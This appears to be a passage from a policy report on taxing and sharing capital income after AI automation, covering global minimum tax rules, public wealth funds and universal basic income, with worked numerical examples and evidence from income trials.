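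A withholding tax makes the local payer deduct tax from the royalty before sending it abroad. It does well in the table even at 10%, but tax treaties commonly cap the rate between the low single digits and the mid-teens. Most governments could not charge the 30% rate used in the simulation without breaking or renegotiating their treaties.

### The global minimum tax

The 15% minimum tax, known as Pillar Two, applies to multinationals with revenue above €750 million. In the example, the haven taxes $60 million of profit at 5%, so the group owes a further 10%, or $6 million. The haven can collect this. If it does not, the country where the group has its headquarters can, and failing that, other countries where the group operates. Booking the profit in the haven then saves the group $6 million instead of $12 million, so it has less reason to do so.

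The customers' country gains only if the company responds by booking more profit there. Much of the money goes to places where companies already book their profits. Ireland expects €5 billion from the higher rate next year and €3 billion a year in the longer term, according to The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026). Speck (2026) reports in *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* that Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda also expect windfalls.

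More than 65 countries had begun to put the global minimum tax into effect by January 2026, according to CommBank's *OECD's global minimum tax deal update backed by 145 countries* (2026). The United States is not one of them. President Trump withdrew the country from the agreement in January 2025 and threatened to retaliate against countries that collected top-up taxes from American companies.

On 5 January 2026 the OECD announced a compromise, the "side-by-side" package. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), it exempts groups with an American parent from the two rules that let other countries collect when the haven does not, on the grounds that US law already taxes their profits enough. Only the United States qualified at the time, according to the accounting network RSM. The exemption does not cover a host country's own top-up tax, the law firm Weil notes, so Ireland can still collect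 15% from an American AI company that books its profit there.

In the International Bar Association's *Unpicking Pillar Two*, Zorka Milin, a corporate transparency campaigner, says the package "simultaneously waters down and preserves" the minimum tax. For American AI companies, the minimum now depends on US law and on what tax havens choose to collect.

### How far capital moves

Estimates of how strongly companies and people respond to taxes are smaller than the political debate suggests. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* uses a figure from Heckemeyer and Overesch (2017), who found that multinationals report about 0.8% less profit in a country for each percentage point by which its tax rate exceeds rates elsewhere. A 20-point gap, like the one between the 25% country and the haven, would therefore move about 16% of profit, but the AI company in the example moves 92%. The 0.8% figure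 is an average that includes cement and car makers, whose profits are harder to separate from their factories, so it probably understates how much profit AI companies can move.

Jakobsen and colleagues (2024), also cited in the simulation, found that the number of very wealthy residents falls by about 2% for each percentage point of wealth tax. On that estimate, about 4% of the people liable for France's proposed 2% tax would leave. Milin argues in *Why Doesn’t the US Tax Its Big Corporations More?* that higher corporate taxes in the United States would not undermine competitiveness.

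These estimates come from economies where most investment needs workers nearby. Trammell and Patel expect capital to become much more mobile after full automation, because robot factories could then be built anywhere, even where few people live. Owners could shift capital by building new machines elsewhere, without shipping existing ones. If two countries have 100 robots each, robots earn 5% a year, and owners spend all the earnings on new robots in the country with the lower tax, that country will have twice as many robots as the other after a little over eight years. If robots earn 100% a year, it will have three times as many after one year.

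Tax havens might also become harder to punish. Their economies are small today because they have few people, so other governments can impose sanctions on them at little cost. A haven with many robots could end up with a larger economy than the countries that want to punish it.

### The case for a higher common floor

When companies can move profit between countries, each country has a reason to undercut the others' tax rates. Suppose two countries each tax $100 billion of mobile profit at 25% and collect $25 billion. If one cuts its rate to 15% and attracts all the profit, it collects $30 billion and the other collects nothing. If the other matches the cut and the profit splits evenly again, each collects $15 billion and has a reason to cut again. A common minimum rate stops the cuts at the agreed level. In Transformer's *Why we need to think about taxing AI*, Spencer Bastani, who co-wrote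 *AI, Automation and Taxation*, says that making up for a large fall in the labour share would require much higher capital taxes and therefore global coordination.

Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* proposes building on the OECD deal with a higher minimum tax rate for the most profitable companies. It argues that AI may shift income from workers to owners and concentrate profits in a few companies while international tax rules remain weak. There is also an efficiency argument for the higher rate, since more of these companies' profit is likely to be economic rent.

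The proposal has two weaknesses. First, countries enforce the present tax floor partly by collecting tax that other countries do not, and American groups are now exempt from that. The United States also has less reason than most countries to agree to a higher floor, since many of the profits belong to its own companies. Second, the revenue from a higher floor alone would still go to the country where the profit is booked. A country that imports its AI would gain much more if the agreement also divided taxable profit among countries according to sales.

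### Poorer countries without a wage advantage

Low wages have helped poor countries attract industry. A clothing company might move its sewing from a country where an hour of work costs $25 to one where it costs $2. It brings machines and methods, local workers produce more, and wages rise. If a robot can sew for $1 an hour anywhere, the company has no reason to move.

Trammell and Patel note that the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest for about 75 years, because importing equipment and know-how makes their underused workers more productive. They expect this catch-up to slow or end with full automation. Income per person would then depend on capital per person. At a 10% return, a country with $200,000 of capital per person earns $20,000 per person, and one with $10,000 earns $1,000. If both reinvest the same share, the first stays 20 times as rich as the second.

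Foreign companies could still build robot factories in poor countries, but that would raise output there by much more than residents' income. Natural resources can solve this problem for only a few countries, such as the Gulf states, whose oil attracts data centres. Foreigners also own many of the developing world's resources, including about half of South Africa's.

Poor countries have better prospects if some necessary work still requires people. Cheap AI could then make their workers more productive, and a village clinic without a doctor might gain more from medical AI than a city hospital would. Even after full automation, poor countries could become richer if competition kept AI cheap, although they might not catch up with rich ones.

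Losing tax revenue already hurts poorer countries more. Bajpai cites an estimate from the Tax Justice Network, a campaign group, that tax abuse costs lower-income countries $47 billion a year, equal to 49% of their public health budgets. Rich countries lose an estimated $433 billion, or 9% of theirs.

African governments, led by Nigeria, pushed for a United Nations tax treaty, which would include a protocol on cross-border services such as AI subscriptions. Negotiators are meeting in Nairobi until 10 December 2026 and aim to present a final text in September 2027. The United States has said it will reject the result.

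## Public and universal ownership of capital

A shareholder's part of a company's profit does not depend on where the company books it. The AI company that moved its profit to a tax haven earned $65 million, of which the customers' country collected $1.25 million. After all taxes, about $61 million was left for the owners. If the customers' country had owned a quarter of the shares, its part would have been worth about $15 million, nearly as much as a 25% tax on the whole profit would have raised.

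A government can own capital through a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund. It can also give every person a stake that pays a return, which economists call universal basic capital (UBC). Unlike a tax, both approaches require the government to acquire the assets first.

### What ownership changes

Dynan and colleagues point out that a tax on profit already gives the government an implicit stake in every business. In the example economy after automation, doubling pensions would take an extra 8.3% tax on capital income, which would raise 15. A fund that owned 8.3% of the capital would earn the same amount.

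Companies can avoid tax more easily than they can avoid sharing profits with a public shareholder. They cut their tax bills to leave more for shareholders, so a public shareholder gains from the same tax planning that reduces tax revenue. Managers could still cheat the public, for example by moving a valuable patent into a company in which the public holds no shares, but they would also be cheating their other shareholders.

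Ownership may also be harder to repeal than a tax. Congress can lower a tax rate with a narrow majority, while Dynan and colleagues expect larger political and legal obstacles to giving up the state's shares. RadicalxChange's *Two Radical Ways to Share AI Ownership* similarly argues that a payment funded by AI profits lasts only while it is politically convenient. People might also see a dividend as income they have earned rather than as redistribution.

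The drawback of public ownership is that the state shares the losses. A tax on profit brings in less in a bad year, but it puts no government savings at risk. A public fund can lose half its value, perhaps in the same recession that reduces other revenue.

### How large the fund would have to be

To cover the annual cost of pensions, the fund must equal that cost divided by the share of the fund that the government pays out each year. If pensions cost 5% of GDP and the government pays out 4% of the fund each year, the fund must be 5% / 0.04 = 125% of GDP.

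| What the fund pays for | Annual cost, % of GDP | Fund at 3% payout | Fund at 4% payout | Fund at 5% payout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Security's 75-year gap | 1.5 | 50% | 37.5% | 30% |
| Pensions | 5 | 167% | 125% | 100% |
| All taxes that fall directly on wages | 14 | 467% | 350% | 280% |

Replacing Social Security's contributions entirely would take about $42 trillion at a 4% payout.

To keep the fund at 125% of GDP, the government can pay out each year only the difference between the fund's return and the economy's growth rate. With a 6% return and 2% growth, it can pay out 4% of the fund. If growth rose to 5% and the return stayed at 6%, the payout would have to drop to 1%, and paying pensions worth the same share of GDP would require a fund of 500% of GDP. Automation would probably raise returns as well as growth, but nobody knows by how much.

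Building the fund takes a long time. If its return exceeds GDP growth by four percentage points, the fund reaches 125% of GDP after about 46 years with government contributions of 1% of GDP a year. Contributing 3% takes 25 years, and 5% takes 18.

If share prices fell 40% and the fund dropped from 125% to 75% of GDP, a 4% payout would provide 3% of GDP, leaving pensions short by 2% of GDP. If the government kept paying 5% of GDP from the fund and prices did not rebound, the fund would run out in about 23 years.

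One advantage of the fund is that it is worth most when wages shrink most. Before automation, paying pensions in the example economy requires the income from 22.5% of all capital. After automation, pensions have doubled, but paying them requires the income from only 10%.

### Where the assets could come from

Most large sovereign wealth funds outside Asia began with oil or other natural resources. The state already owned these resources, so it could save the proceeds without taking anything from private owners. Senator Bernie Sanders cites these funds as precedents for public ownership of AI companies. In *Silicon Valley Socialism*, Cameron (2026) objects that technology companies are very different from the industries behind the funds. Unlike an oil field, which stays where it is, an AI company can lose its researchers and its lead within a year or two. Radio spectrum and orbital slots are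 closer equivalents to oil fields.

A government without such resources could borrow to buy shares. If it borrows at 4% and the shares return 6%, it keeps 2% of the amount borrowed each year. Paying for pensions of 5% of GDP would then require borrowing 250% of GDP, about two and a half times today's US federal debt. Dynan and colleagues call this a leveraged bet on business capital, similar to one Japan's government has made in recent decades. They warn that if budget forecasts count the expected return without allowing for risk, the public finances will look better than they are.

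*Sharing the Algorithm*, by the legal scholars Bearer-Friend and Polcz, proposes a one-off tax on generative AI companies, paid in shares. To give the public 10% of a company with 100 million shares worth $100 each, the company would issue 11.1 million new shares to the government. The share price would fall to $90, so existing owners would lose a tenth of the value of their shares, but the company would keep all its cash, staff and computers. A company that has never made a profit could therefore pay the tax. US law has a precedent for taxes paid in goods: LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* cites a 1929 Supreme Court decision that let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells.

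Bearer-Friend and Polcz want the tax to be one-off because even a low annual rate would eventually give the government control. They consider three kinds of stake:

- The company issues the same mix of shares that it already has. This is simple, but the public also gets part of any business that has nothing to do with AI.
- The company moves its AI business into a subsidiary and hands over part of that. Managers could then shift profit out of the subsidiary, with no other outside shareholders there to object.
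- The company issues a new kind of share whose votes, board seats and claim on profit are set by law.

They expect owners to argue in court that the tax is a seizure of property, for which the government would have to pay the market price.

The plan by Berkeley academic M. B. Garman covers large companies in general. Growiec and colleagues describe it as a compulsory transfer of part of these companies' market value to a public fund, which would issue equal "supershares" to everyone. Contributions could depend on domestic sales, so a company could not avoid them by moving its headquarters.

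If companies had to give the public new shares equal to 1% of their existing shares every year, the public would own 9.5% after ten years, 18% after 20 and half after about 70. An investor who expected a 6% return would get about 5%, so this would work like a 1% annual wealth tax. Reboot's *Equity Tax* points out that taxing shares gives companies a small incentive to pay out profits instead of investing them, which a one-off tax would not do if investors believed it wouldn't be repeated.

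The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* would fund a citizens' dividend by auctioning permits for robots and AI chips. In its scenario, countries let the economy double no more than once a year, and only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37, according to a podcast summary by Rodriguez and Cox. The dividend starts at $45,000 per person in 2032, according to Webull's *New Think Tank Forecast Sparks Jim Chanos' SpaceX Jab*. Paying that to every American adult now would take more than a third of GDP, so the plan depends on the growth it describes.

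Growiec and colleagues note that under this plan a few people still own the robots and chips, and only the proceeds are shared. How much the public gets depends on how long a permit lasts. Suppose a permit lets its holder earn $30,000 a year beyond the cost of the robot. At a 5% return, bidders would pay up to $600,000 for a permanent permit. If those earnings later doubled, so would the permit's value, and the holder would gain the extra $600,000. If the government instead rented out permits each year, the public would receive that gain through higher rents.

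### Alaska, Norway and Sweden

In 1976 Alaskans amended their constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's oil and mineral royalties into a Permanent Fund. The legislature can spend the fund's earnings but not the royalties deposited in it. The fund has over $89 billion and paid residents $1,000 each in 2025, according to a summary of Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*.

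Alaska's dividend is far smaller than its fund could pay. State law lets the legislature take about 5% of the fund's average value each year, which would be roughly $6,000 per resident, but most of the money goes to the state budget. The dividend has been easy to cut, even though the fund itself has been hard to abolish. In 2016, after the oil price collapsed, the governor vetoed about half of the dividend. The state's supreme court ruled in 2017 that the legislature has to approve the payment every year.

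Norway taxes oil companies' profits at 78% and owns stakes in the fields, and since 1996 it has paid the proceeds into a fund. At the end of 2025 the fund was worth more than 20 trillion kroner (about $2 trillion), around four times GDP. Under a 2001 rule, governments may spend only the fund's expected return after inflation, on average over time. Politicians first put this at 4% a year and lowered it to 3% in 2017. At 3%, the fund can provide more than 10% of GDP a year, twice the cost of the pensions in the table.

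Despite its name, Norway's Government Pension Fund Global pays into the general budget. The country's fiscal rule also protects the budget from bad years by tying withdrawals to the fund's expected return, not its actual return. When the fund lost 14% in 2022, government spending did not have to fall with it.

Sweden tried to use company profits to build public ownership. In 1975 the trade union economist Rudolf Meidner proposed that large companies issue new shares worth a fifth of their profits each year to union-run funds. A company that earned 10% a year on its shareholders' money would have issued 2% more shares each year, and the funds would have owned half of it after 35 years.

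Business owners fought the plan, and tens of thousands of people marched against it in Stockholm in 1983. The Social Democrats passed a weaker version that year. Five regional funds bought shares with the revenue from a tax on high profits and a small payroll charge, and each had to pay the pension system a return of 3% above inflation. A centre-right government took office in 1991 and abolished the funds, which by then owned only a few per cent of the stock market. Much of their money, roughly 20 billion kronor, went to research foundations.

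A single change of government was enough to end Sweden's funds, which counts against the idea that ownership is hard to repeal. One likely reason is that Swedes received no cheques from the funds, so they had no payments to lose. The funds were also a project of one party and the unions, whereas parties on both sides of Norwegian politics have supported Norway's fund.

### The proposals of 2026

In an April 2026 policy paper, OpenAI called for a public wealth fund, financed by AI companies and the government, that would pay its returns directly to citizens. The paper also supported taxes on automated labour but gave no rates, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Calls for AI Taxes to Protect Safety Nets*. Anthropic has also suggested sovereign wealth funds with stakes in AI.

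President Trump told reporters in June that making the public a partner in AI companies "would be a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the US government a 5% stake (Abdullahi 2026, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*). A 5% stake in a company worth $1 trillion would be worth $50 billion. At a 4% payout, it would provide $2 billion a year, or about $6 per American.

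Sanders's bill, introduced the same month, is ten times as ambitious. It would impose a one-time tax of 50% of the shares of every company with at least $200 million in annual AI sales. Companies with other businesses would have to split them off within 90 days. According to the bill's summary, the fund would be worth $7 trillion and pay out 5% a year, enough for more than $1,000 per person. The annual payout of $350 billion would be about a fifth of what Social Security pays out.

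The payout would be difficult to sustain. Fast-growing companies often pay no dividends, so the fund would have to sell shares to raise the money. Selling 5% of its holdings every year would halve the public's stake in about 14 years. The $7 trillion figure also depends on investors valuing the companies as highly after the tax as before it.

The federal government would own half of each company, so it would bear half of any loss in the companies' value, even though it would have paid nothing for its shares. The summary's claim that the companies would bear the losses and the government would not is misleading. If prices fell 40%, the fund would shrink to $4.2 trillion and the annual payout to $210 billion.

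The tax is also one-off only for companies that are already large. A newer company would owe nothing until its AI sales reached $200 million, and then owe half its shares. Suppose an investor pays $50 million for a tenth of a start-up that has a one in ten chance of being worth $10 billion. The stake is worth $100 million on average without the tax and $50 million with it, so the investor would expect no profit.

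Polcz and Bearer-Friend (2026), in *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs*, write that the bill adopted their framework. But their own article did not envision a controlling stake, and half the shares would let the government block almost any decision.

A survey found that 69% of Americans support moving half of AI companies' stock into a public fund (Stanciuc, *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, 2026). Roll Call nevertheless considered Sanders's bill unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress (*Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026).

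Two proposals would take less. Mills (2025), in *A Plan for Economic Security in an AI Future*, suggests passing a tax on company shares now but having it take effect only if an index of job losses rises far enough. Syed, Akarma and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots*, would ask companies that receive large public grants, computing or contracts for 1% to 5% of their shares. A company could refuse by turning down the public support, so owners would find it harder to call this a seizure.

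### A state fund or individual accounts

The government could put the shares in an account for each person instead of holding them itself. Dynan and colleagues describe two extremes. In one, everybody receives shares in an index fund on reaching adulthood and can sell them at any time, perhaps with a penalty for selling before old age. In the other, everybody has a claim on a state fund. They can never sell the claim or borrow against it, and the government turns it into a pension when they retire.

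Letting people sell their accounts gives them more freedom, but many would soon own no shares. Suppose everyone gets shares worth $20,000 that pay $1,000 a year. Someone who loses a job or falls ill may need the $20,000 now, and the buyer will be someone with money to spare. If 3% of the remaining holders sold all their shares each year and never bought any back, half the population would own none after 23 years.

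Russia tried something close to universal capital ownership in 1992, when its government gave nearly every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold their vouchers for a few dollars or put them into investment funds that collapsed, and a small number of buyers ended up with much of the country's industry.

Even if sales were banned, stakes would become unequal if people could add to them. With a $20,000 stake earning 5%, a person who spent the $1,000 return each year would still have $20,000 after 30 years, while one who reinvested it would have $86,000. Growiec and colleagues therefore argue that people should not be able to transfer or accumulate UBC stakes. The government would also have to cancel stakes at death and issue new ones at birth, or later generations would start with nothing.

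With all these rules, UBC closely resembles a state fund that pays everyone an equal dividend. Holders cannot use their stake in an emergency and might not feel like owners. But the payment rises automatically with capital income, whereas Growiec and colleagues expect capital owners to lobby for slower growth in a tax-funded basic income.

### Private companies and political interference

A fund that buys only listed shares misses companies' early growth, as ordinary savers do. Trammell and Patel expect this problem to get worse if wealth becomes very concentrated, because a company that can raise all the money it needs from a few rich investors has little reason to list. Dynan and colleagues warn that buying into private companies would be complex and could lead to prominent losses. In 2024 Norway's government refused to let its fund invest in unlisted companies. A tax paid in shares avoids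 this problem because it applies to private companies too.

Trammell and Patel would also make it easier for companies to go public, or harder for them to stay private, and would let small savers pool their money to get the returns large investors get.

A state that owns a large part of an industry has a financial interest in that industry's success. If a new safety rule lowered the value of AI companies by 10%, Sanders's fund would lose $700 billion and each American would lose about $100 a year. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, argues that the government would have an incentive never to let the companies fail. The bill forbids using the fund's money for bailouts, but Congress could still pay for them with other money. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may themselves want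 a public stake as insurance against regulation.

The commission running Sanders's fund would also have conflicting duties. It would have to promote workers' welfare, public safety, competition, the environment and sound finances. Voting against layoffs, for example, might promote workers' welfare but reduce the dividend that people without jobs depend on.

Norway avoids most of these conflicts by investing only abroad and holding no more than 10% of the votes in any company, but its fund has still faced political disputes. In 2025 the fund sold its shares in the American machinery maker Caterpillar over Israel's use of the company's bulldozers, and the US government protested. Norway's parliament later suspended the ethical rules behind the sale, partly out of concern that they might force the fund to sell its shares in large American technology companies.

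### Would people without economic power keep their share?

Some economists and political scientists believe democracy spread because industry depended on workers, who could organise and stop production. On this view, if machines made workers unnecessary, voters would eventually lose their political power, and the owners of the machines could end any redistribution. Dynan and colleagues quote an essay by Trammell and Patel in support of this argument, but the essay attributes it to others and disputes it.

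Trammell and Patel reply that people can have power without being needed for production, because they may still be able to do great damage. They also expect redistribution to become easier as long as democracy lasts, because governments would no longer have to let people keep most of their earnings to encourage work, and voters tend to see inherited capital as less deserved than wages. But they think control of production would stay in many hands only if capital itself were redistributed.

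Pensioners show that a group can defend its income without being able to strike. Most Social Security beneficiaries do not work, yet Congress has been very reluctant to cut the benefits of people who have already retired. Pensioners vote, and they have the support of workers who expect a pension themselves. In a fully automated economy, a large majority of voters would rely on public payments, so they would lose those payments only if their votes stopped counting.

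State ownership of capital would not protect citizens from losing political power. Kuwait has had a sovereign wealth fund since 1953, and its government pays for generous public services and jobs without taxing citizens' incomes. In 2024 the emir suspended the elected parliament, and the fund stayed under his government's control. A ruler with such income does not need citizens' taxes, and Trammell and Patel note the worry that a ruler with an army of robots might not need citizens' consent either.

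Individual stakes would spread control more widely and be harder to take away unnoticed. But owners would still depend on courts to enforce their claims, and a government that could ignore elections could also ignore the courts.

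## Universal basic income: cost, financing and evidence

Once a government has taxed owners, or earned a return on shares it owns, it has to choose who gets the money. A universal basic income (UBI) gives everyone the same regular cash payment, whatever they earn and whether or not they work. Growiec and colleagues note that no country has adopted one permanently. Alaska pays every resident a dividend, but $1,000 a year is far too little to live on.

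Suppose a 45-year-old loses her job and can find only part-time work paying $20,000 a year. Four kinds of payment would treat her very differently.

| Payment | Who can get it | If she takes the $20,000 job |
|---|---|---|
| UBI of $15,000 | Everyone | She keeps the $15,000 |
| Means-tested benefit of $15,000 that shrinks by 50 cents for each dollar earned | People with low incomes | Her benefit falls to $5,000 |
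| Job guarantee paying $30,000 | Anyone willing to do a public job | She gives up the public job and its wage |
| State pension | People over the pension age, usually in line with past pay | She gets nothing yet, but the job adds to her later pension |

The means test costs her $10,000 of the $20,000, just as a 50% tax would. This can put people off working. *The employment effects of a means-tested guaranteed income policy* (Verlaat, Todeschini and Ramos, 2025) reports a randomised trial in Barcelona of a generous benefit for low-income families. After two years, recipients were 22% less likely to work than the control group. The effect was smaller where the benefit shrank more slowly as earnings rose.

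### What $15,000 each would cost

Paying every American $15,000 a year would cost more than $5 trillion, according to Dynan and colleagues. That is nearly as much as the federal government now spends on everything except defence and interest, and about 95% of the taxes collected in fiscal 2026. Yet $15,000 is slightly below the poverty line for someone living alone.

The basic income would cost roughly a sixth of GDP. An extra income tax of about 21% on everybody, or an extra spending tax of about 25%, would pay for it if nobody changed their behaviour or evaded the tax.

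Much of this money would go back to the people who paid it. Suppose five people have an average income of $75,000, and a 20% tax on their incomes funds a $15,000 payment to each of them.

| Income | Tax | UBI | Change in income |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $2,000 | $15,000 | +$13,000 |
| $30,000 | $6,000 | $15,000 | +$9,000 |
| $50,000 | $10,000 | $15,000 | +$5,000 |
| $85,000 | $17,000 | $15,000 | −$2,000 |
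| $200,000 | $40,000 | $15,000 | −$25,000 |

The government collects and pays out $75,000, but the two richest people together pay only $27,000 more than they receive. It could get the same result by sending $13,000, $9,000 and $5,000 to the three poorest people and collecting $2,000 and $25,000 from the other two. Economists call this a negative income tax. *Negative income tax and universal basic income in the eyes of Aiyagari* (Chang, Han and Kim, 2024) shows that it can reproduce a UBI exactly under a flat income tax.

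The $5 trillion therefore overstates what richer people would lose, but not the tax rate. Everyone in the table would pay 20 cents of each extra dollar they earn, on top of existing taxes, however the government arranges the payments.

### If a UBI replaced pensions

UBI plans often replace some or all existing benefits, which makes them look cheaper. But a UBI of $15,000 a year is less than two thirds of the average Social Security retirement benefit, so the average retired American would lose more than $7,500 a year if it replaced Social Security. The table shows what would happen to several households in that case, before any new tax.

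| Household | Change in yearly income |
|---|---|
| Retired person with an average benefit | Loses more than $7,500 |
| Retired couple, both with average benefits | Loses more than $15,000 |
| Retired person with a benefit of $9,000 | Gains $6,000 |
| Employed person living alone | Gains $15,000 |
| Working couple with two children | Gains $60,000 |

Abolishing Social Security would save about $1.7 trillion, a third of the UBI's cost. Most of the rest would have to come from new taxes, which would reduce or reverse working households' gains.

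The poorest people could also lose. Hilary Hoynes and Jesse Rothstein, cited by Dynan and colleagues, found that a UBI would send a much larger share of public money to households without children, pensioners or disabled people than existing programmes do. It would also send more to middle-income households and less to poor ones. Protecting current recipients would cost extra.

One compromise would leave Social Security unchanged and pay the UBI to everyone else. With 71 million people on Social Security, that would cost about $4.1 trillion, plus the cost of topping up benefits below $15,000. Retirees would keep their full benefits, and those with low benefits because they had spent years out of work would be raised to $15,000.

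### A fifth of output for everyone

A UBI is easier to pay for from capital income after automation. If the government in the example economy pays out 20% of output in equal shares, the UBI costs 40 after automation. Raising that from capital income of 180 takes a tax of 22.2%, on top of the existing 15%. Before automation, a UBI of 20% of output would have cost 20, but capital income was only 40, so the extra tax would have been 50%.

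If the 60 workers and 20 pensioners are the whole population, everyone gets 0.5. The next table compares their incomes after tax, excluding income from assets and assuming the UBI replaces pensions.

| | Before automation | After automation, with the UBI |
|---|---|---|
| Worker who keeps a job at the old wage of 1 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Worker who loses their job | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Pensioner | 0.45 | 0.50 |

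Someone who loses their job is more than a quarter worse off, even though the economy produces twice as much. Pensioners are slightly better off than before, but they would receive 0.90 if their pensions had kept pace with output.

The extra tax on capital income could be lower than 22%. Existing taxes raise 33 after automation. If other public services still cost 15, as they did before, 18 would be left for the UBI, and a tax of about 12% on capital income would raise the remaining 22. However, if foreigners owned half the capital and paid nothing, raising the full 40 would take a 44% tax on resident owners' capital income.

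The sums assume that capital income stays at 180. In the earlier model of an economy without workers, raising the tax on capital from 15% to 37% would cut growth from 4.2% to 2.0% a year. The payments would start higher than under a lower tax but grow more slowly.

### The tax does much of the redistribution

Growiec and colleagues point out that an equal payment to everyone leaves the variance of incomes unchanged, because the differences between incomes stay the same, and that any effect on the variance depends on how the government finances the payment.

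Suppose one person has wages of $20,000, and another has wages of $40,000 and capital income of $60,000. Each gets a basic income of $15,000, so the government must raise $30,000 in tax.

| Tax that pays for the UBI | First person ends up with | Second person ends up with | Gap (was $80,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15,000 from each person | $20,000 | $100,000 | $80,000 |
| 50% of wages | $25,000 | $95,000 | $70,000 |
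| 25% of all income | $30,000 | $90,000 | $60,000 |
| 50% of capital income | $35,000 | $85,000 | $50,000 |

If the money came from an oilfield and nobody paid tax, the gap would stay at $80,000. The second person would have 3.3 times as much as the first instead of five times, so relative measures of inequality would still fall.

Growiec and colleagues find that the effect of a capital tax on inequality depends on how the government spends the revenue. The tax reduces inequality less if the revenue subsidises wages, and increases inequality if it subsidises AI. In the layoff-trap model, a UBI does not change firms' decisions to automate.

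### Keeping up with the economy

A UBI that buys the same amount every year takes a smaller share of output as the economy grows. The table starts with a payment worth a sixth of output per person, or about $15,000 in the United States now.

| Growth in output per person, per year | Payment as a share of output per person after 30 years |
|---|---|
| 2% | 9% |
| 5% | 4% |
| 10% | 1% |

Growiec and colleagues suggest linking UBI payments to total output or to capital. In the example economy, a UBI of 20 before automation would end up at very different levels depending on the rule.

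| What the UBI follows | Total UBI after automation | Share of output |
|---|---|---|
| Prices | 20 | 10% |
| Output | 40 | 20% |
| Capital income | 90 | 45% |

Under the last rule, the UBI would always equal half of all capital income. Linking it to capital income matters most while capital owners' share of output is rising, because a payment linked to output would then grow more slowly than capital income.

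With either link, a bad year would also cut the payments of people who may have no other income. If capital income fell 30%, a UBI of 0.5 linked to it would fall to 0.35. The government could instead link the UBI to average capital income over the past five years, so that one such year would reduce it only to 0.47. The government would then need savings or borrowing to cover the difference.

### What people did with the money in trials

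Many economists worry that people will work less if they receive unconditional payments. Researchers in several countries have tested this by paying randomly chosen people and comparing them with others who got much less or nothing.

| | United States | Germany | Finland |
|---|---|---|---|
| People paid | 1,000 people on low incomes, aged 21 to 40 | 107 people living alone, aged 21 to 40, none unemployed at the start | 2,000 unemployed people |
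| Monthly payment | $1,000 for three years | €1,200 for three years | €560 for two years, in place of a benefit of the same size |
| Comparison group | 2,000 people who got $50 a month | 1,580 people | Other unemployed people on the same benefit |
| Effect on employment | 4.1 points fewer in the labour market | None found | Six more days of work in the period measured |
| Effect on hours per week | 1 to 2 fewer | 1.3 fewer | Not reported |

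In the American trial reported in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024), the payments raised average household income by 40%. Recipients' income from other sources was about $1,800 a year lower than the comparison group's. Their partners also worked less, so the household's other income fell by about 28 cents for each dollar received.

Recipients spent most of the extra time on leisure. Vivalt and colleagues found no improvement in the quality of recipients' jobs and no significant increase in the number who earned degrees or started businesses. Recipients felt better in the first year, but the difference then disappeared.

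The reduction in work was moderate, at 5 to 6% of income and hours. The government lost little tax revenue, partly because the recipients had low incomes. But the reduction in work grew over the three years, so a permanent payment might have a larger effect.

The German result looks more favourable, but the trial was small. *Basic income and labor supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) can rule out only changes in employment of more than five percentage points in either direction, so its data are consistent with a fall of 4.1 points, as in the United States. About 3% of recipients moved to part-time work, and about 3% more enrolled in training or education.

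Bernhard and colleagues estimate that the government lost about €90 a month in taxes and contributions per recipient, or 7.5% of the payment. The estimate is imprecise, and the true loss could be zero. Applied to a UBI of $5.1 trillion, 7.5% would be about $385 billion a year, not counting how people might respond to the taxes that fund it.

Finland's basic income trial gave recipients no extra money while they were out of work, but let them keep the €560 a month if they found a job. For a full-time job paying €2,400 a month, this raised the gain from working by 23% of the wage. Even so, *Removing welfare traps* (Verho, Hämäläinen and Kanninen, 2022) found no significant change in days of employment in the first year. Recipients also no longer had to look for work, but many kept using employment services.

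The six extra days of work in Finland's experiment were measured over a period that fell mostly in the second year. By then the government had tightened the rules for unemployment benefits, which affected recipients and the control group differently, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the basic income. *Results of the basic income experiment* (Ministry of Social Affairs and Health, 2020) also reports that recipients were more satisfied with their lives and less lonely and depressed than the control group. Only 31% of recipients and 20% of the control group answered the survey, so these differences may partly reflect who chose to answer.

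Small trials can overstate or understate the effects of a basic income. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute, counts at least 122 US pilots between 2017 and 2025. In the 30 randomised pilots with published results on employment, the share of recipients in work rose by 0.8 percentage points on average. In the four with at least 500 recipients, it fell by 3.2 percentage points. These four deserve more weight because many of the small pilots lost touch with a large share of their participants.

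Alaska's dividend is useful evidence because it is permanent and goes to nearly everyone. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu, cited by Bernhard and colleagues, found that it had no effect on employment but raised part-time work by 1.8 percentage points. Employment may have held up partly because people spend the dividend locally, which creates jobs. But the payment is too small to show what people would do with $15,000.

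### What the whole-economy models add

The trials gave money to a few people without raising taxes to pay for it. They also could not show how a UBI might affect wages, saving or children's education. Economists use models of the whole economy to estimate these effects.

Daruich and Fernández (2024), in *Universal Basic Income*, model families who risk losing work, cannot borrow freely, and spend money and time on their children's skills. They find that a UBI makes people much worse off overall, however the government finances it. In an earlier version, they found that older people gain while younger people and future generations lose.

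Most of the loss comes from the effect on children's skills. If parents invest less in those skills, the next generation earns less and there is less income to tax. Parents might invest less partly because higher taxes would let their children keep less of what those skills earn.

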